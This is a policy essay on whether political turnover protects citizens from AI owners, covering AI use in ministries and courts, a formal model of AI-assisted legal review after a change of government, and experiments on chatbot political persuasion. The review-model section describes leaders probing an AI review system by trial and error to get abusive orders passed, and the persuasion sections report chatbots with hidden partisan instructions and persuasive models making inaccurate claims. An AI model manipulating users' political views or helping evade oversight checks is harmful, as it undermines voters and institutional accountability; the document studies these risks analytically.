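Critics think the main purpose was intimidation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, said the group wanted lawmakers to avoid taking any risks on AI safety or tech regulation. Such caution would be hard to detect, because there is no vote to count when a legislator quietly drops a bill.

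It would also be a cheap way to keep the law unchanged, since 41 senators can block most bills. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes. But a national framework that overrode state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too, so a deadlocked Senate would leave state laws in force. It would also leave programmes such as Social Security without updates as conditions change.

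Voters pushed in the opposite direction. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A former White House adviser predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than industry money. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. But the Democratic victory is weak evidence that voters were punishing AI companies, because many were also angry about inflation and President Trump. The laws the new Congress passes, if any, will be a better test.

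### How far citizens could rely on incumbents

The strongest argument for incumbents is that they would defend what the law already gives people. Judges and career officials have spent decades applying rules, and many would refuse to take away a pension or a vote without legal authority. In 2025, for example, American judges ordered agencies to take back dismissed workers. Citizens have also long expected programmes such as Social Security to continue, and a legislator who has spent years promising to protect it would find it hard to change sides. For now, most voters also want more protection from AI. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, two-thirds of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

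But respect for established rights also covers owners' property. A judge who thought like the justices who struck down New Deal laws might block a tax or a forced sale of computing power even with no sympathy for AI companies. Some holdovers would also gain personally from higher share prices, rely on donors who would, or work for a state that depends on taxes from AI companies.

The argument from voters has a different weakness. Legislators listen to constituents because they want to win the next election, and newcomers want that as much as long-serving members do. If fear of voters protects citizens, the protection comes from elections, and slow turnover adds little. Slow turnover might even weaken the protection, since members in safe seats have less to fear. Judges with life tenure don't face voters, so only their convictions and their reading of the law would lead them to side with citizens.

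Premise 4 therefore holds up fairly well when AI owners need to repeal a protection that is popular and clearly written into law. It is much weaker when citizens need something new, because holdovers can delay that too, and they have little say over private gains that no law covers. Suppose AI replaced a fifth of all taxable wages over ten years and nothing else changed. Social Security would lose about 18 percent of its income, even if every member of Congress had voted to leave the programme unchanged.

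## Do officeholders still decide when their staff and advisers are AI systems?

Few officeholders read everything they sign or write everything that appears under their names. The fifth premise of the turnover argument is that they still make the decisions, so a judge or legislator who keeps her seat and her convictions also keeps her influence. If AI staff chose what she read and drafted what she signed, an institution's decisions could change even if no officeholder left.

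### One decision on its way through an office

Suppose a labour minister is considering a levy on firms that replace employees with AI, to fund retraining. Her ministry asks the public for comments and receives 30,000. She will read a four-page summary, so whoever writes it determines whether she learns that small and large firms object for different reasons. Some governments already use AI to process such comments. In 2025, the Scottish government tried Consult, a British tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, on a proposal to regulate cosmetic procedures.

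Officials then narrow dozens of possible policies to three or four. If they leave out a tax on computing power, the minister may never think to ask for one. The drafters have to define when a firm has "replaced" an employee, and a firm that stops hiring might owe millions under one definition and nothing under another. Once the levy is law, caseworkers rule on thousands of exemption requests that the minister will never see.

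Human staff can slow a decision at any of these points. An economist may dispute the estimated costs, a lawyer may refuse to approve the draft, and either may talk to a journalist. In February 2025 the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting head of their office resigned instead, and her letter explaining why soon became public. At least six other prosecutors resigned before the department found lawyers willing to sign the request to dismiss the case. A judge granted the dismissal, but made it permanent so that the government could not pressure the mayor by threatening new charges.

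Staff dissent often achieves little. In 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority warned in a memo that the authority had treated parents accused of childcare benefit fraud improperly and should compensate them. Her managers ignored it. The memo became public in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then, thousands of families had spent years in debt.

AI staff could also raise objections, and might raise more than a tired official would. But an adviser who dislikes an AI system's memo can keep asking for new ones until one supports what he wants. Nobody resigns, and nobody else may ever see the earlier drafts. To get the same result from twenty analysts, he would have to persuade or replace many of them.

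Kulveit and colleagues think governments' reliance on people is one of the main things keeping them aligned with human interests. Officials apply rules with discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. But governments have strong reasons to replace these people with AI. An AI system under a government's control does not take bribes, build a rival power base or challenge orders on grounds of conscience, and a state that kept human staff might fall behind other states. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to bring some benefits, including better public services and less petty corruption.

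They also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Elections and oversight boards could survive this, but a board examining an AI system's decision might need another AI system to make sense of it. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how far any state has gone. Nobody would have to plot on behalf of AI owners for this to happen, since each office could adopt AI for its own good reasons.

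Friction from human staff doesn't always favor the same political side, either. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may work slowly on the levy, and replacing him with an AI system could make the minister more effective.

### Announcements and measured use

The best-known AI officeholder is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented as a member of his cabinet in September 2025. It began as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, but Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government had given no details of how people would oversee it or what would prevent manipulation. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's reasoning that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear retaliation, which matters in a small "country of cousins".

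People still build and instruct such a system, though, and they have relatives they could favor. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama was still promoting Diella at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. Diella's cabinet title and Rama's speech don't show that the system decides who gets a contract.

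The United States publishes more useful evidence, because federal agencies have to list their uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the official inventory grew from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, an increase of 105 percent. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 percent, because it starts from a higher figure for 2024. Part of the growth reflects better reporting and one agency, NASA, whose list grew by about 2,260 percent to 425 uses, according to FedScoop.

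Generative AI, the kind that could write a minister's briefing, started from a much lower base. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. These counts are a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a use can be anything from a chatbot for a few employees to a system that processes benefit claims. Among all AI uses in the 2025 inventory for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60 percent were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

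The inventory is also a poor guide to whether officials still decide. In 2024, agencies had to flag systems that affected people's rights or safety if those systems would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2025 rules instead cover uses that are "the principal basis" for an outcome. An AI summary that omits an important fact could sway a decision without being its principal basis. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these changes by saying the system was not the principal basis for a decision. They also omitted some of the required information about how they were managing risks for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use.

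Outside contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed AI systems for which agencies disclosed who developed them. An agency without its own experts may struggle to tell whether a system favours certain outcomes, though contractors don't necessarily control the resulting decisions.

Elsewhere, officials often measure time saved instead of influence. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear gain in productivity.

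Evidence from legislatures is mostly anecdotal. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In September 2025 leaders of the US House announced that they would give Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff. That figure shows how many staff could get access, but not whether they use the tool to schedule meetings or to write amendments.

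### In judges' chambers

Judges are the best-studied group. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly. The table shows what the judges and others in their chambers used AI for.

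| Use in judicial work | Judges reporting it |
|---|---|
| Legal research, by the judge | 30.0% |
| Legal research, by others in chambers | 39.8% |
| Reviewing documents, by the judge | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions, by the judge | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents, by the judge | 1.8% |
| Making decisions, by the judge | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. These figures are rough because judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, and only six respondents sat on appeals courts. Fifteen respondents were also inconsistent about what counts as using AI, saying they did not use it in their work after reporting elsewhere in the survey that they used one of the listed tools.

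A few judges said they weren't sure whether their staff used AI. About a quarter had no official policy on it, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a third permitted or encouraged it. A ban may not stop staff from using it. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and both later told the Senate that someone in chambers had used an AI tool. In one case an intern had used ChatGPT against the judge's rules.

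Early adopters have gone somewhat further. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report on judges who already used generative AI. They found it most helpful for administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches, though some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. These judges are not representative of the judiciary, but their use may indicate how other judges will come to use AI.

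### Do officials follow the advice?

A judge may read AI-written research and not follow it. Before language models became common, researchers studied whether judges follow algorithmic advice by looking at risk scores, which estimate statistically how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime.

Judges given risk scores often kept their own habits. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider the scores when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that bail decisions changed markedly at first but release rates rose only slightly, and both effects faded as judges returned to their earlier practices. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from them, for example by being more lenient towards young defendants. Kosuke Imai and colleagues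 (2023) randomly varied whether a Wisconsin judge saw risk scores and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Civil servants do not seem to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or an expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had involved a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary.

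These results support premise 5, but AI staff give a different kind of help. A risk score is one number, which a judge can compare with her own reading of the case. A language model can supply the reading itself, including the summary of the facts and the relevant precedents, so she may have no independent reading to compare it with.

Experiments with language models give more reason for concern. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing money between four city departments. Participants first proposed a budget, then discussed it with a chatbot and could revise it. Some chatbots had hidden instructions to lean liberal or conservative. People tended to shift their budgets toward the chatbot's leaning, even when it went against their own party's. But the participants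 were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a real mayor would know more about the departments and hear from the people who run them.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges' decisions depended partly on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless. Posner and Saran later found that GPT-5 was similarly strict about legal rules. If judges accepted first drafts from such systems, the law could become more rigid without any judges being replaced. The experiments don't show whether judges would accept such drafts.

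On this evidence, premise 5 was still mostly true of American judges at the end of 2025. It is harder to assess for ministries, because there is plenty of information on how many AI systems they have but very little on how often officials overrule them. The most useful experiment would give real officials AI-written briefings that differ only in which options they leave out, but researchers have not yet run one on any scale.

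### When a new government inherits the system

AI could also weaken officials who stay in their posts by making their cooperation less necessary. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of how this might happen after a change of government, in a setting where AI systems help determine whether official actions comply with law and procedure.

The model has three stages. First, laws and long-term investments establish safeguards that limit how many versions of an action political leaders can submit for review, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out policy, and let courts or other bodies reverse abuses quickly. Then a government under pressure to cut costs or delays adopts AI-assisted review. The government chooses what share of official decisions go through this review (*x*) and how standardised the criteria are (*s*). Finally, a successor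 takes over who, with some probability, is an autocrat who wants to escape the limits on his power.

Many government actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, but the review process must either pass or flag each one. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". Stable criteria make this boundary easier to learn, because an autocrat can submit an order, see whether it gets flagged, change the wording or the justification, and try again.

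Suppose an officeholder wants a regulator to harass his opponents while appearing to follow the law. In an ordinary agency, he would need many officers to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them might refuse or leak. With AI-assisted review, he needs one version of the instructions that the system accepts, which it can then apply to thousands of cases.

In the model's simplest form, the probability that an autocrat succeeds through actions that pass review is

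*p* = 1 − e^−(*μ*₀ + *η* × *x* × *s*)

Here *μ*₀ (mu) is the vulnerability without the standardised system, and *η* (eta) measures how much the system adds. Stronger safeguards reduce both. Because *x* and *s* are multiplied, standardised criteria are more dangerous when the system covers more decisions.

If a country is unwilling to accept a probability above some limit *L*, the system becomes too exploitable once its share of decisions exceeds

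critical *x* = (−ln(1 − *L*) − *μ*₀) / (*η* × *s*)

This example uses invented numbers: a limit of 50 percent, *μ*₀ = 0.1 and *η* = 2. The system can handle about 59 percent of official decisions before crossing the threshold when *s* is 0.5, but only 37 percent when *s* is 0.8. A government that already used it for half of its decisions would cross the threshold just by standardising the criteria.

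Governments can't easily avoid this by leaving the difficult cases to people. If the system refers 20 percent of its cases to human reviewers, and they have time to review only 5 percent of all government decisions, the system can cover at most a quarter of those decisions. To use it for more, the government must hire more reviewers or let the system settle more of the difficult cases by a standard rule.

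Standardisation also has a benefit, because consistent records make blatant abuse easier to detect. If *F*₀ is the probability that blatant abuse succeeds, the probability that an autocrat succeeds by at least one of the two routes is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^−(*μ*₀ + *η* × *x* × *s*)

The next table uses the same invented numbers, with half of all decisions going through the system. It assumes that the first steps towards standardisation do much more to prevent blatant abuse than later ones.

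| Standardisation (*s*) | Blatant abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 59% | 65% |

Moderate standardisation reduces the total risk, but going further raises it again because later reforms prevent little additional blatant abuse while making the boundary easier to learn. Peterson therefore distinguishes records that help outsiders challenge a decision from reusable criteria that help insiders get around it. Such records always reduce risk in the model, but in practice the same reform often increases both. Even a later democratic government might fix only part of the problem, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

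This model is theoretical and has no empirical estimates, so it can't be used to judge whether any country is near the threshold. Peterson accepts that if clearer rules shrink the grey area between legal and illegal actions quickly enough, the extra risk from standardisation could disappear. He also expects the effect to be weaker where AI only gives advice, which covers most of the judicial use that Jaitley and colleagues found. But the model makes the testable prediction that, after a change of government, contested actions that pass official review will be more common in agencies that rely more heavily on standardised AI review.

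The model is relevant even if the successor isn't an autocrat. A government friendly to AI owners could use the same trial and error to find lenient interpretations of the labour minister's levy, without removing the career officials who might have objected. Agencies that lost many employees, as American ones did in 2025, would have fewer people left to notice this.

### Older incumbents and fewer beginners

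AI staff might also slow turnover by helping older politicians stay in office. A legislator in her eighties who struggles to follow long documents could have an AI system summarise them, remind her what she said last time and draft her replies. Human aides already do much of this for some ageing politicians, and there is little direct evidence yet that AI delays retirement.

Human aides can also reveal when someone is no longer able to do the job. In 2023 a US federal appeals court suspended one of its judges, Pauline Newman, then 96, after staff described memory lapses and confusion, and she refused the medical tests her colleagues wanted. She disputes their account, and doctors she chose found her fit to serve. The inquiry depended heavily on what people around her had seen. If an AI assistant quietly compensated for a judge's lapses, people might notice much less.

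If AI help kept judges in office for an average of 31 years instead of 26, a court's half-life would rise from about 18 years to 21. A new political side with three of nine seats would wait an average of more than 11 years for a majority, instead of 9.5, even if it filled every vacancy. Longer service would further slow political change only if those judges still made their own decisions. If they depended on AI to keep working, they might hold office mostly in name during the extra years.

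AI could reduce the number of people preparing to replace officeholders. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that convincing AI output makes managers think they have replaced human skill, so they hire fewer beginners. The loss becomes obvious only later, when the organisation needs experienced people who understand how its systems work and why. Rohde draws mainly on research about software and has no new data, so applying the argument to other professions that train people on the job relies on analogy.

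The analogy seems reasonable for politics and law. Six of the nine current US Supreme Court justices once clerked there, and the British party leaders David Cameron and Ed Miliband both started as political advisers. If parties and ministries stopped hiring young researchers, future candidates might come more often from families or companies that could train them privately. Courts may change less, since a judge gains little from leaving a funded clerkship empty.

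Beginners also learn to spot errors by doing the work themselves. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. She was well placed to check because she had already done the research. A later generation of clerks who always started from an AI draft might be less able to catch such errors, although better tools would also make fewer of them.

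Hiring fewer beginners would at first leave current employees as a larger share of the staff. Suppose 4 percent of a ministry's staff leave each year. If it replaces them all, people who work there today will make up about 66 percent of its staff after ten years. If it replaces only half, they will make up about 81 percent of a smaller staff. The average outlook of the human staff would change more slowly, but they would be doing less of the work.

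### Could AI staff make officials more independent?

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that obey a wide range of laws even when their users tell them not to, especially when the agents work for the government. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to whoever gave the orders and willing to break the law if they could get away with it. An AI system that refused illegal orders could preserve some of the protection that human officials provide, and it would not depend on a salary as they do.

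Requiring AI staff to follow the law would help most against blatant abuse. In Peterson's model, the more persistent problem is an action that passes legal review but still weakens the limits on power, and a law-following system might carry it out. Someone must also decide what the law means when it is disputed. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order making his and the attorney general's legal interpretations binding on executive branch employees. If AI staff had to follow the same interpretations, they could obey the law as they understood it and never refuse anything the president wanted. It would be safer to let courts settle disputed questions and to report refusals to an independent inspector, since a minister could easily conceal a refusal that no one else saw.

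Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making AI output understandable enough for people to navigate the law without help. They regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because agencies and companies will want to evade rules that burden them heavily. They also propose AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep pace with other AI systems. That would preserve human influence by relying more on AI, so control of the delegates would matter a great deal.

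Governments could also buy from several competing suppliers, so that no single company shaped every briefing. An official could put the same question to three systems and look closely wherever they disagreed. This should catch some errors and some attempts to favour one company. But systems from different suppliers may share training data and weaknesses, and Peterson cites research showing that methods of manipulating one model sometimes work on others.

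Good AI advice could still be an improvement for officials who have little help now. A member of the US House can employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject Congress deals with, and many state legislators have far fewer, so lobbyists do some of the work that staff would otherwise do. In 2019 a newspaper investigation found that, over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 had become law. With an AI system, a legislator could check in minutes whether a lobbyist's draft had appeared in other states, who had promoted it and which exemptions it contained. Lobbyists would have AI too, but their advantage might shrink because legislators start with so much less help.

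That benefit depends on whether the suppliers share a stake in the answer. Systems from competing AI companies might give the labour minister very different advice about which company deserved a contract. But all the companies would lose business if her levy discouraged firms from replacing employees with AI, so it would not reassure her much if their systems all advised against it. She would want advice from at least one system that her own staff had tested and ran on public computers, and from an economist who had worked out the costs without it.

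## Can AI change voters faster than generations do?

The companies that supply officials' AI staff also supply chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use every week. If those chatbots could change voters' minds permanently, the electorate could move toward AI owners' views before younger voters replace older ones, and premise 1 of the turnover argument would fail. Researchers have found that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political views by several points. How much this threatens the premise depends on how long the shift lasts and how many voters would complete such a conversation.

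### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. In the average version of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

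The models persuaded people most when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. But in the most persuasive versions, about 30 percent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point.

These results matter more because AI also persuaded people better than skilled humans did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose issues they expected to argue well, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also did better than professional canvassers. Among people who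 initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

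People's views of well-known politicians are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point preference scale, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement.

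Effects were larger in Canada's 2025 election, where chatbots raised stated support for Mark Carney by 5.0 percentage points and for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2. The effect for Poilievre fell to 2.5 points when the chatbot was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports effects of more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. The demands of AI owners are probably more like that ballot question than a choice between Trump and Harris, since few voters have thought much about a tax on computing power.

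### How much of the shift lasts

Only a lasting change counts as conversion, and many experiments end too soon to detect one. The first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four chatbots against short videos of human advocates on immigration and the minimum wage, but it measured people's attitudes immediately afterwards.

Some researchers followed up with their participants later. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment with about 50 people. The table shows what these and the larger studies found at follow-up.

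| Study | What AI tried to change | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | A small trace |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | The full effect |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
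| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on UK policy, using GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on UK policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to a charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The follow-up after five to ten months is the most useful for judging conversion. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of their participants again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not this analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence.

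The one exception, on moral judgments, is weak evidence of a lasting change. The two-week result was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers removed two outliers. In another chatbot experiment, described in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the main effects did not persist at follow-up.

This fits the panel studies' evidence of settled dispositions, although the average doesn't quite return to where it was. The remaining 1.9 points could come from many people moving slightly or a few changing sides.

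### A year of conversations and a year of replacement

A rough calculation can show whether AI could outpace generational turnover:

yearly shift = immediate effect × share that lasts × share of voters reached

Suppose a group friendly to AI owners arranges one conversation a year with 10 percent of voters. That is the share of people who use chatbots for news in a given week, according to an international survey in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026). With the figures from the longest follow-up, the average view would shift by

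12.9 × 0.14 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18 points a year

The earlier example assumed 2 percent yearly turnover and a 20-point gap in views, so replacement shifted opinion by 0.4 points a year. On these numbers, AI would shift opinion a little less than half as much.

The calculation for AI assumes that ordinary voters would respond as strongly as the participants did and that nobody would argue for the other side. It also treats the effect that remained after several months as permanent, though it might keep fading. The next table changes one of the three numbers at a time.

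| Number changed | Low value | Yearly shift | High value | Yearly shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect (12.9 points) | 2.5 points | 0.04 | 15.9 points | 0.22 |
| Share that lasts (14%) | 3% | 0.04 | 26% | 0.34 |
| Share of voters reached (10%) | 1% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.90 |

The low value for the immediate effect comes from the American election experiment, and the high value comes from the most persuasive configuration in the 2025 British study. The values for the share that lasts come from the confidence interval at the longest follow-up. For reach, 1 percent is the share of people who call AI their main source of news, and 50 percent is a guess at what a very successful campaign might achieve.

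Reach matters most, and it is the only one of the three factors that raises the shift above 0.4 points a year, the rate of generational replacement. The conversations would match that rate if they reached about 22 percent of voters. If they reached everyone, they would shift opinion by 1.8 points, as much as replacement does in four and a half years.

Opponents can use the same tools, so the net shift depends on the difference between the two sides' reach. If one side talked to 10 percent of voters and an equally persuasive opponent talked to 8 percent, the net shift would be only 0.04 points a year. Persuasive AI doesn't have to be expensive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by having another model choose its most persuasive replies. The small model was then at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much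 larger model.

The result also depends on how much the generations disagree. Old and young Americans differ by four points on regulating AI, so generational replacement would move opinion by about 0.08 points a year. The AI conversations could match that by reaching fewer than 5 percent of voters. AI could therefore overtake replacement quite easily on some of the issues that matter most to AI owners, mainly because replacement would change opinion so little.

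Over a longer period, generational replacement continues without anyone organising it. A yearly campaign could keep up only if the second and third conversations on an issue had as much lasting effect as the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. If people have fixed dispositions, they might return to them after each conversation. But in the alternative model from Gelastopoulos and colleagues, where each experience permanently adds to a person's history, many small effects could accumulate.

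A temporary shift can also have lasting results if it comes just before an election. Suppose a chatbot reached 10 percent of Canadian voters in the final week and raised their support for one candidate by 5 percentage points. His overall share would rise by half a point, enough to decide a close race. The voters might all return to their old views within a year, but the winner would still be in office, and with a large enough majority his party could start replacing judges and officials. Generational turnover could then give little protection, even if Premise 1 is entirely right about voters.

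### Who would have these conversations?

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour for taking part, and their conversations on policy issues typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing business taxation with a chatbot for free. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this as perhaps the most important practical limit on AI persuasion, since the long, fact-heavy conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to have.

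The people AI reaches most easily may also be among the harder ones to influence. In the Reuters Institute survey, 19 percent of people extremely interested in news used chatbots for it weekly, compared with 7 percent of those not very interested. People on the far left and far right also used them more than average. Both groups probably know more about politics than most people, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

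Many voters also distrust chatbots. Only 20 percent of people trust news from them, though 44 percent of chatbot users do. Distrust may do more to keep people from talking to a chatbot than to protect them from persuasion once they do. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

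AI owners may not need to campaign, because people already bring questions to their products. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that up to 13 percent of eligible British voters sought political information from a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election. A group that wants to tax AI companies can build its own chatbot but can't choose how ChatGPT describes the tax. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to AI models, the suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

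A short answer to a voter's question would probably have much less effect than a 14-minute argument, though. Suppliers would also risk getting caught, because journalists and rival companies can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times and publish the results. The supplier might then lose enough customers to outweigh the votes it gained.

There is very little evidence from real elections. Campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and a firm called Convos has published a case study of its own work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but that study is not an independent test. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point and note that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

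Even a lasting change in attitudes might not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, measured partly through petitions. But how much a conversation changed someone's attitude poorly predicted how much it changed their behaviour, and fact-heavy conversations, which work best on attitudes, worked less well on actions. In a better test, a campaign's chatbot would contact a random selection of voters, and researchers would compare their turnout and opinions with everyone else's several months after the election.

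### Growing up with chatbots

AI might have its most lasting influence on people whose views have not settled. Courthouse News Service's *Survey* (2026) reports that 64 percent of the 1,458 American teenagers in a Pew survey from autumn 2025 used chatbots, and that about three in ten did so daily. The youngest of the teenagers surveyed will be able to vote from 2030.

Most of this use has little to do with politics. According to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), more than half of teenagers had used chatbots to find information or get help with schoolwork. About one in five had used them for news, 16 percent for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Researchers have published much less on how often teenagers ask chatbots about politics.

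Young adults also use chatbots for news more than older people do. In the Reuters Institute survey, 17 percent of the youngest age group did so weekly, compared with 5 percent of the oldest. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that overall use of chatbots for news had stopped rising in the UK and the US, while it doubled in countries such as Greece.

An AI assistant can influence political views without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with three language models. The models tended to favour the Democrat, though they weren't told to persuade anyone, and the Democratic lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study covered adults of all ages and doesn't show how long the change lasted. No experiment has yet followed teenagers into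 adulthood to see whether the assistants they grew up with shaped their politics.

The effect may be larger on young people. A teenager could consult the same assistant for years about her homework, her friendships and the news, whereas participants in the experiments talked to an unfamiliar one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but it is unknown whether this applies to a familiar chatbot.

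Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, but so far they also expect AI to do more harm to society. They might turn against AI companies while still relying on their products, much as many people complain about social media companies but keep their accounts.

If assistants did shape young people's views for life, the electorate's views would shift as new cohorts replaced older ones. Suppose assistants made every new cohort 5 points more favourable to AI owners than it would otherwise have been. At 2024 American death rates, people who are not yet adults would make up about 19 percent of the electorate after 12 years, which would move the average view by about one point. After 24 years, the average would have moved by 1.9 points, about as much as one conversation with every voter would move it in a single year.

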